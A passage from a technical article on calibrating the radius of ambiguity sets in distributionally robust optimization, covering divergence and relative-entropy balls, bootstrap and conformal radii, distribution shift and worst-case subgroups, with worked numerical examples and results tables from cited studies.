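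Neither theorem gives a radius that is usable in practice. Le and Malick state their constants, so their theorem can be checked. Suppose the largest loss, the entropy, the critical radius and the one remaining constant in their formula all equal 1, and the failure probability is 5%. The radius must then exceed 293/√n, and the theorem applies only above 2.6 million samples. With 10,000 samples, the formula would give a radius of 2.9, which is nearly three times the critical radius and makes the bound vacuous. The theorems explain why radii of order 1/√n can work, but the modeller still has to find the constant from the data.

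### Calibrating a divergence ball

For divergence balls, the constant is available in closed form. John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong let the size of the ball be ρ/n and showed that the worst-case loss is then approximately

average loss + √(ρ × variance of the losses / n).

The second term is √ρ standard errors of the average loss, so for large n the certificate is an ordinary upper confidence limit. A one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the average, which corresponds to ρ = 1.645² ≈ 2.71.

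Suppose 400 samples have an average loss of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The radius of the ball is 2.71/400 = 0.0068, and its square root is 0.082. The certificate is 0.50 + 0.082 × 0.40 = 0.533.

The value 2.71 applies when the chi-squared divergence is defined as the average squared relative change in weight, as in the first section. Some authors and software halve it, and the radius must then be 1.35/n. The radius must also be 1.35/n for relative entropy, which is close to half the chi-squared divergence when the weights change little. A modeller who uses 2.71/n with a halved divergence adds 2.33 standard errors and gets a 99% limit instead.

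Strictly, the limit applies to the lowest achievable loss, and the trained predictor's loss is higher. With few parameters the difference is of order 1/n, which soon becomes negligible next to a margin of order 1/√n as n grows, but with many parameters it can be significant. In the regression with 20 features and 200 samples, the rule adds about 0.15 to a training loss of 0.90, giving a certificate of 1.05. This is below the average out-of-sample loss of 1.10, and the reliability is only about one third.

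Rare large losses cause a different failure. Suppose the loss is 1 in one case out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. In 74% of datasets with 30 samples, every loss is 0, and no reweighting can raise the average. The certificate is then 0, below the true expected loss of 0.01, so its reliability is at most 26%, however large the ball.

### A fixed relative-entropy radius

Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn argue for a ball whose size does not shrink. They measure a distribution Q by the relative entropy

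D(P̂, Q) = Σ P̂(z) log( P̂(z)/Q(z) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes z, and they admit every Q for which this is at most r. Q can then give probability to outcomes that are missing from the sample, unlike the reweightings above.

When the number of possible outcomes is finite, large-deviation theory implies that the probability of the empirical distribution being at least r away from P falls like exp(−rn). The certificate's failure probability therefore falls at least that fast. Van Parys and colleagues also show that, for large samples, no other certificate computed from the empirical distribution is lower if its failure probability must fall at this rate for every P.

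With a fixed radius, the certificate is not consistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true expected loss as the sample grows. Suppose an event has probability 0.3 and causes a loss of 1 when it occurs. The certificate is the largest probability q for which D(P̂, Q) is at most r, where Q gives the event probability q. The table holds the event's share of the sample at 0.3 and compares a fixed radius of 0.05 with a radius of 3/n, which keeps the failure probability below 5% because exp(−3) is about 0.05.

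| Samples | Certificate, r = 0.05 | Failure probability at most | Certificate, r = 3/n | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.7% | 0.42 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.34 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0.31 | 5% |

A fixed radius and a shrinking one differ little with 100 samples. With 10,000, the fixed radius still overstates the probability by half, while providing a level of certainty that hardly anyone needs. A fixed radius makes sense if the modeller wants failures to become exponentially rare as data accumulate, but for 95% reliability at every sample size, the radius should shrink.

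The direction of the relative entropy is useful in either case. If an event never occurs in 100 samples, a radius of 3/n gives an upper bound of 3% on its probability, which matches the rule of three, a standard approximation in medical statistics for events not yet observed. However, the guarantee that the ball contains P does not carry over to continuous data, because a relative-entropy ball around the samples never contains a continuous distribution.

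### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates reliability by imitating the draw of a new training set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use it as follows:

1. Draw n samples from the training data with replacement, and repeat this to get k resamples. Each resample leaves out about a third of the original samples, which serve as its validation set.
2. For each resample and each candidate radius, train a robust predictor, record its certificate and estimate its loss on the validation set.
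3. Select the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the estimated loss in at least the target share of resamples, such as 90%.
4. Retrain on the original data with this radius, and report the new certificate.

In a test on the ten-asset portfolio problem, with 50 resamples and 200 simulated training sets, the robust portfolios' reliability was noticeably above both the 90% and 75% targets. The selected radii fell roughly as 1/√n.

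For comparison, they bootstrapped a certificate for ordinary training by adding a constant to the training loss, and its reliability closely matched the target. A modeller who wants only a reliable bound can therefore get one without robust training. In the one-feature regression, adding 2.33/√n to the training loss gives a 95% bound in large samples without changing the predictor. Robust training needs a radius of 1.16/√n to give the same bound, and that radius more than doubles the expected excess loss.

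Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that the robust portfolios exceed the target because the resamples overlap. Another cause is that resampling exaggerates the noise. For a single fixed model, the average loss on a resample differs from the average on its validation set by about 2.2 standard errors of the training loss, while the training loss differs from the expected loss by about one standard error. The selected margin is then about 2.2 times too large, and a target of 90% produces a reliability of over 99%. The exaggerated noise cannot be the whole explanation either, since it should also affect the certificate for ordinary training.

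Small validation sets have the opposite effect. With 30 samples, each resample leaves out about 11, so the worst 20% of the left-out samples are only two values. As the previous section showed, estimating the tail loss from so few values gives a result that is too low on average, which favours radii that are too small.

The same paper applies a simpler rule to a related task, bounding the probability that a chosen portfolio beats the three riskiest assets. In each of k folds, the rule finds the smallest radius at which the upper bound is at least the share observed in the validation fold, then averages these radii. The radii shrank faster than in the portfolio problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn attribute this to the fact that the task involves no decision, so the radius has to offset only noise, not optimistic bias from training. The rule doesn't target a specific level of reliability,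 so a modeller who needs one should use the bootstrap.

### Learned and conformal radii

A modeller who faces many similar problems can use experience with some of them to set the radius for the next. In Guo's framework, a model learns to predict the radius from tasks whose true distribution is known, usually because the tasks are simulated, so the distance between that distribution and the centre can be computed.

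The predicted radii can be too small, so Guo corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin. For each of T further calibration tasks, he subtracts the predicted radius from the true distance. He then adds the k-th smallest of these errors to the next predicted radius, where k is 95% of T + 1, rounded up. With 99 calibration tasks, this is the 95th smallest error. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that their order carries no information, the ball with the corrected radius contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%.

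At this level the method needs at least 19 calibration tasks. In a test on real financial returns, Guo had only 12 periods for calibration. The formula required the thirteenth smallest error, but there were only 12, so the radius was infinite.

Guo compared four radii on simulated newsvendor problems and on portfolios of five assets with 25 samples. The ball with the bootstrap radius is centred at the empirical distribution, and the other three are centred at a predicted one. Coverage is the share of tasks in which the ball contained the true distribution, and regret is the excess loss.

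| Problem | Radius rule | Coverage | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Newsvendor | Learned | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Newsvendor | Learned and conformal | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Newsvendor | Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |
| Portfolio | Bootstrap | 0% | 0.029 | 0.0033 |
| Portfolio | Learned | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.0033 |
| Portfolio | Learned and conformal | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.0033 |
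| Portfolio | Fixed | 100% | 1.119 | 0.0033 |

Conformal calibration reached the target in both problems, but it was not consistently better. The learned radius for the newsvendor was already large enough without it. As explained earlier, the radius does not affect the newsvendor's order, so the higher regret comes entirely from the predicted centre. The 95.5% coverage is an average, and coverage ranged from 84% to 98% across particular combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

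The portfolio results are the best evidence that covering the true distribution is unnecessary. The bootstrap ball never contained the true distribution, yet the certificate was valid in every task under all four rules. The extra coverage only made the certificate less informative. For an equally weighted portfolio, the conformal radius adds 0.30 to the certificate, while the bootstrap radius adds 0.06. The portfolio coverage figures were calculated with an approximate distance, which differed from the exact distance by 25% on average in the ten test cases where both were available. An error of that size would hardly change the conclusion.

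### Conformal thresholds without a radius

Sometimes the bound is on a percentile rather than an average. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies thresholds that a new score, such as a prediction error, should stay below with a given probability. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at a higher percentile of the past scores than the nominal one. The robust method takes the nominal percentile and adds a radius, the furthest that any part of the distribution may move.

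The conformal correction needs only independent samples. With 59 past scores, the threshold is the largest of them, and we can be 95% confident that it covers at least 95% of new scores. With fewer scores, the conformal threshold for this guarantee is infinite.

The robust threshold is always finite, but a certified radius requires a lower limit m on the density of the scores. For K scores and a failure probability β, the radius is

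(1/m) × √( log(2/β) / (2K) ).

If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, then m = 1, and 1,000 scores give a radius of 0.043. If the density falls to 0.1 anywhere in the range of the scores, the radius is 0.43. For a normal distribution, m is zero, and this method cannot certify any radius. Since m is rarely known, Long and colleagues note that practitioners tune the radius instead and lose the guarantee. They recommend conformal prediction as the default, and a tuned radius mainly for small samples with heavy tails, where the conformal threshold can be far too high.

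### Changing the ball instead of its radius

A ball centred far from the true distribution needs a large radius no matter how much data there is. Suppose a forecasting model predicts that demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, which gives outcomes below 30 a probability of 30%, but half of actual outcomes fall below 30. A ball centred at this forecast must stay large as more data arrive, because the forecast does not improve.

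*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) corrects the ball with held-out data. The method records the forecast percentile at which each actual outcome fell and estimates how these percentiles are distributed for the given inputs. It uses this estimate to construct a map that moves the forecast's values to where they should have been. In the example, the forecast's median moves from 50 to 30. Applying the map to every distribution in the ball shifts the ball's centre and changes the distance that defines it.

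The radius then has to cover only the error in the estimated map and the error from representing the forecast by a finite number of scenarios. Both errors shrink with more data and more scenarios, so the radius can go to zero even though the original forecast stays wrong. The theory requires that the outcome is a single bounded variable with a continuous distribution and that the calibration data were not used to fit the forecast. It also takes a bound on the estimation error as given, so the modeller needs a trustworthy bound for the method used to fit the map. In simulations and an application to power outages, Zhou and colleagues report lower regret than with the uncorrected forecast or a retrained one, especially when retraining could not remove the error.

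Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also change the shape of the set, by dividing the data space into regions and limiting the transport out of each one separately. With a single radius, the worst-case distribution can use all the allowed transport in the one region that matters most for the decision. They calibrate the regional limits numerically so that the set reaches a chosen coverage over a class of distributions that the modeller specifies. They do not provide a finite-sample guarantee, so the stated coverage can be wrong if the true distribution lies outside that class.

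## What if the data met in use come from a different distribution?

A predictor may be used on data from a target distribution T that differs from P, the distribution of its training data. As in the drift example in the first section, more training data give a better estimate of P but do not bring P closer to T. A radius meant to protect against the shift should therefore approach the distance between P and T, rather than zero, as data accumulate. A radius chosen to cover P, as in the previous section, shrinks as data accumulate, so the ball it defines may soon exclude T.

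The training data do not show how large the shift will be. Blanchet and colleagues write in their 2024 review that the choice of radius is then "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on the modeller's attitude to risk.

Cross-validation cannot detect that a distribution shift calls for a larger radius. Its validation folds come from the training distribution P, so with enough data it selects the radius with the lowest expected loss under P. Two modellers with the same training data get the same radius, even if one faces no shift and the other faces a large one.

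In the regression with Y = X + noise from the section on fixed radii, cross-validation with unlimited data leads to the true coefficient of 1, even if the feature may shift by up to 0.5 in the order-2 distance. This coefficient gives a root mean squared error of 1.00 without a shift and 1.50 in the worst case. The robust optimum, a coefficient of 0.42, gives errors of 1.15 and 1.37. Choosing it raises the error under P by 15% and reduces the worst-case error by 9%, which makes sense only if the modeller takes such shifts seriously.

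### Performance on hard cases

For divergence balls, a fixed radius amounts to training on the hard cases. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, develop the theory for a predictor that should do well on nearly all inputs, including those from groups that nobody has labelled. For a chi-squared ball of size r, the worst-case loss equals

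min over η of { η + √(1 + r) × √( average of (ℓ − η)₊² ) },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it does not. Losses below the threshold have no effect, and a larger ball raises the threshold.

Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences in which the penalty for giving a sample more weight grows like the k-th power of its relative weight. Chi-squared is the case k = 2. A smaller k penalizes very large weights less, so the worst-case distribution can concentrate on rarer cases.

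This protection can slow learning. For bounded losses, the gap between the predictor's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks at a rate of 1/√n if k is at least 2, but only n^(−(k−1)/k) if k is between 1 and 2, up to logarithmic factors. With k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as much data instead of four. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all distributions.

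The rate is slow because of rare losses. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs in one case in 1,000 and all other losses are 0. A chi-squared ball of size 1, which limits the average squared relative weight to 2, lets the adversary raise the probability of the loss to 3.3%. If k = 1.5, so that the same limit applies to the average 1.5th power of the weights, the adversary can raise it to 11%. But 37% of datasets with 1,000 samples contain no such case, so their estimated worst-case loss is 0. The slow rate applies to the hardest distributions, and the central limit theorem for fixed radii still gives errors of order 1/√n in a single well-behaved problem.

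In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on 60,000 images, mostly handwritten, and varied the share that were typewritten. The robust classifier used a chi-squared ball of size 100, or 50 under their definition, which halves the divergence. The table gives error rates on typewritten test digits.

| Typewritten share in training | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
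|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.17% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Robust training raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training data contained no typewritten digits, robust training helped little overall, because reweighting can only emphasise cases that the training data contain. It also raised the error on the digit 6 from 35.6% to 38.4%.

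### Known tolerances

Sometimes the modeller knows how far the data can move. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, a radius of half a degree covers its errors. In adversarial training, which defends image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs, the radius is the largest alteration that the classifier should withstand. A common limit in image benchmarks is 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Each training step alters every input to make the loss as high as possible within this limit, then updates the model on the altered inputs.

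A tolerance on each feature value limits how far each sample can move, whereas an order-2 ball limits only the root mean square movement over all samples. In the regression, if no feature value can be off by more than 0.5, the best coefficient is 0.52, compared with 0.42 under the order-2 ball, because the adversary can no longer move samples with large residuals further than the others.

A theorem supports matching the radius to the size of the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss under T for bounded L-Lipschitz losses and an order-1 ball. Apart from terms that do not depend on the radius, the bound is

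L × (distance from T to the ball around P) + (worst-case increase in the loss of the best predictor for P).

Until the ball reaches T, each unit added to the radius lowers the first term by L and raises the second by at most L. Beyond that point, the first term is zero and the second cannot decrease. The bound is therefore lowest when the radius equals the distance from P to T.

This result concerns an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may not improve. In an example from the same paper, every training value z equals 1 and the loss is |1 − xz| for a decision x between 0 and 1. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, and so does robust training at every radius below 1, so such a ball gives a valid guarantee if it contains T but doesn't improve the decision.

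### The smallest subgroup to protect

For a divergence ball, the modeller can instead choose the smallest share α of the population that the predictor should serve well. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors proposed a chi-squared ball of size

r = (1/α − 1)².

A ball of radius (1/0.2 − 1)² = 16 contains the distribution of every subgroup that makes up at least 20% of the training population, so the modeller does not need to know who belongs to which group.

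The formula gives a larger radius than necessary. To turn the population into a 20% subgroup, the adversary multiplies the weights in the group by 5 and sets the others to zero. These are relative changes of +400% for a fifth of the cases and −100% for the rest, so the divergence, which is the mean squared relative change, is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. In general, a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough for a subgroup that makes up a fraction α of the population, so a radius of 16 protects every subgroup down to about 6%.

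Limiting each relative weight to 1/α, with α = 0.2, gives a still smaller set, whose worst-case loss is the average of the worst 20% of losses. If losses are normally distributed, this average is 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.52 for the worst case in a chi-squared ball of size 4 and 2.10 in one of size 16.

The share α is easier to discuss with non-specialists than a divergence. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest setting α on principle, for example at 20%, or matching it to a known group that is hard to serve. In dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin, they use the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of the data. At α = 5%, the exact chi-squared size is 19, while the formula by Hashimoto and co-authors gives 361.

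Duchi and Namkoong tune the radius on validation groups that differ by design. They sort the training data by outcome into five groups, hold out 20% of each, and select the radius with the lowest loss in the worst group. In a simulation where 10% of cases came from a hidden minority, this lowered the minority's loss and raised the average loss only slightly. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, the method can select a positive radius even with unlimited data, but it protects only against shifts that resemble the differences between the groups.

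### Shifts between past periods or sites

A modeller with data from several years can measure the distance between each pair of consecutive years and use the largest distance as the radius. Suppose the five most recent yearly changes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. If the next change is exchangeable with these, the probability that it exceeds 0.4 is at most one in six. A predictor that will stay in use for two years needs distances measured across two-year gaps.

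Sampling noise inflates these distances, especially in high dimensions. Two samples of 1,000 points from the earlier ten-dimensional cube are typically at least 0.21 apart, even though both come from the same distribution. The modeller can estimate how much of a measured distance is noise by splitting one year's data at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

*Distributional Robustness and Transfer Learning Through Empirical Bayes* (Law, Bühlmann and Ritov, 2023) uses variation between populations to predict a parameter in a population without data. It treats each population's parameter as a draw from a common distribution, estimated from the observed populations. If a mean varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for a new hospital is about ±0.39 around the overall mean. More patients per hospital do not shrink the interval below that width.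 The method gives a confidence interval, not an ambiguity set, but an order-2 ball needs a radius of 0.39 to include a mean shift of that size.

### A small labelled sample from the target

With even a few labelled cases from T, the modeller can compare radii directly. In the regression, suppose the shift that is worst for the coefficient of 1 has occurred. That coefficient then has a mean squared error of 2.25, compared with 1.80 for the robust optimum of 0.42. The modeller picks the better of the two about 86% of the time with 20 labelled cases and about 99% of the time with 100.

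With 100 cases she could also fit the regression directly on the target data, giving an average error of about 1.82. Tuning only the radius becomes more attractive when the model has too many parameters to estimate from a small sample.

The labelled sample used to tune the radius may not have to match the target distribution exactly. In a simulation with a continuum of subgroups, Duchi and Namkoong trained on 1,000 samples and tuned the radius on 100 from an intermediate subgroup. The predictor did well on an extreme subgroup that never appeared in training, with little increase in average loss.

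### Reporting losses at several radii

If none of these methods gives a single credible radius, the modeller can report the worst-case loss for a range of radii. The table shows this loss for three coefficients in the regression. The entries are root mean squared errors, and the last column assumes the user can accept an error of up to 1.4.

| Coefficient | No shift | Shift up to 0.25 | Shift up to 0.5 | Shift up to 0.75 | Largest acceptable shift |
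|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.42 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 0.58 |

The coefficient of 0.42 has a lower worst-case error than ordinary training only if shifts can exceed about 0.27. A coefficient of 0.69, the robust optimum for a radius of 0.3, is nearly as good as 0.42 at a shift of 0.5 and adds much less error if the distribution doesn't change.

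Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate the smallest subgroup size at which a model's worst-case loss stays below a limit set by the user. A model is fragile if its loss stays below the limit only for subgroups larger than 40% of the population, and it performs well on small groups if this holds for subgroups as small as 2%.

In robust satisficing, the modeller sets an acceptable reference loss instead of a radius, and training minimises the rate at which the expected loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the data. Li, Mao and colleagues compare the bounds for the two approaches and find that setting a radius does better if the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while satisficing does better if she knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

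### Tuning on source data and on target data

Most experiments on tuning under shift concern settings other than the radius. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz established the approach with DomainBed, a benchmark of images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They compared validation on the pooled training domains, on a held-out training domain, and on the target domain. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) report in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that, on DomainBed, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for shift.

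In the newest results, leaving out a whole domain to imitate a shift worked less well than pooled validation. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers with 64 combinations of settings such as learning rate and dropout, and measured each one's accuracy on the target in eight tasks. Pooled validation chose settings that were on average 0.94 percentage points less accurate than the best combination, compared with 2.06 points for leaving out one domain at a time. Both rules avoided clearly bad settings, since the median combination was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, depending on the task.

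Zaveri then fixed a combined rule and tested it on 14 new tasks. The rule shortlisted 16 combinations by pooled validation and chose among them by their average accuracy on left-out domains, minus a penalty for variation between domains. It beat pooled validation by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96, but did worse in nine of the 14 tasks. Every choice had improved the robustness score on the training domains.

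Pooled validation would look worse in these results if the setting being chosen were a radius. A bad learning rate harms a classifier under both the training distribution and the one met in use, so validation on the training domains can detect it. The best radius, however, depends on how the two distributions differ.

The severity of the shift also affects how well validation on source data predicts performance. Lawal and colleagues tuned 12 methods for prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets, using only source data. Improvements in validation predicted improvements on new data from the same distribution and under mild shifts. Under hard shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the correlation between the two was 0.04. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval.

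Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) directly compare two ways of choosing radii in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Their ambiguity set is centred on unlabelled target inputs. One radius limits how far these inputs can move, and a second limits how the method mixes label predictions from several classifiers trained on subsamples of the source. They selected both radii either with ten labelled target cases per class or by leaving out source domains. The table gives accuracy on the target; the three tasks with digit images used ten unlabelled target images per class.

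| Task | Ordinary training on source | Radii tuned on source | Radii tuned on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 59.6% | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits | 63.4% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Postal digits to handwritten digits | 60.4% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 48.4% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 35.5% | 76.0% | 85.0% |

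Labelled target data improved the choice of radius in every task, by 0.7 to 9 points. The last two rows probably overstate its value. Their target is a single group, such as water birds photographed on land, so all target cases have the same label, and tuning on them favours a classifier that predicts that label more often. This problem does not affect the digit tasks. Radii tuned on the source already give most of the gain over ordinary training. However, both versions use target inputs that ordinary training lacks, so the gain is not evidence for tuning a ball around the source data.

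### Balls with the wrong shape

A ball treats all shifts of the same size alike, although most of them may never occur. Li, Namkoong and Xia object that researchers choose these sets for mathematical convenience, which makes the shifts hard to interpret and the predictors too conservative.

Suppose the shift in the regression consists of measurement error in the feature, independent of everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new distribution lies inside the ball of radius 0.5, but the robust optimal coefficient for that radius, 0.42, has a root mean squared error of 1.17, compared with 1.12 for ordinary training. The best coefficient for the new distribution is 0.80, which corresponds to a radius of only 0.2. The larger radius protects against measurement error that is correlated with the noise in Y, and because the two are independent here, this protection makes the predictions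 less accurate.

The ball can also fail to contain the distribution met in use. If the relation reverses to Y = −X + noise, the new distribution is 1.41 away from the original. A ball large enough to include it gives a coefficient of zero, as does any ball with a radius above 0.707. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that changes in the mix of subgroups can move the target distribution far outside a small ball around the source.

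Results on real tabular data are accordingly mixed. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier findings that robust training was ineffective against real shifts in such data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares several ambiguity sets on five benchmarks:

| Method | Average score | Score in the worst subgroup |
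|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| Limit on each weight | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-squared ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Relative-entropy ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 72.9 | 46.0 |

The chi-squared ball improved the score in the worst subgroup, while the relative-entropy ball lowered both that score and the average. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, outperformed two of the three robust methods in the worst subgroup and had the highest average score.

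One option is to change the shape of the set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures (2020)* lets the adversary reweight cases only by their features, so it cannot single out cases whose losses are high because of noise. When models trained on 1,500 red wines were used to predict the quality of white wines, training against this adversary gave lower losses than ordinary training or training against an adversary that could reweight features and outcomes together.

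Outside information can also shape the set. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio problem in which option prices show how much the market expects returns to vary. The adversary can move a return further for the same transport cost when the expected volatility is high. If the volatility measure for one sample is four times the average, the adversary can move that return twice as far. A modeller who knows the groups in the data can let the adversary change only their proportions.

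A plain ball's guarantee holds for every distribution inside it, including ones that nobody thought of. This is a good reason to use a plain ball when the modeller can bound the size of a shift but knows nothing about its form. The guarantee does not help with a reversed relation, but a small labelled sample would be enough to detect one. With 20 cases from the reversed distribution, the estimated coefficient would be about −1, with a standard error of 0.22.
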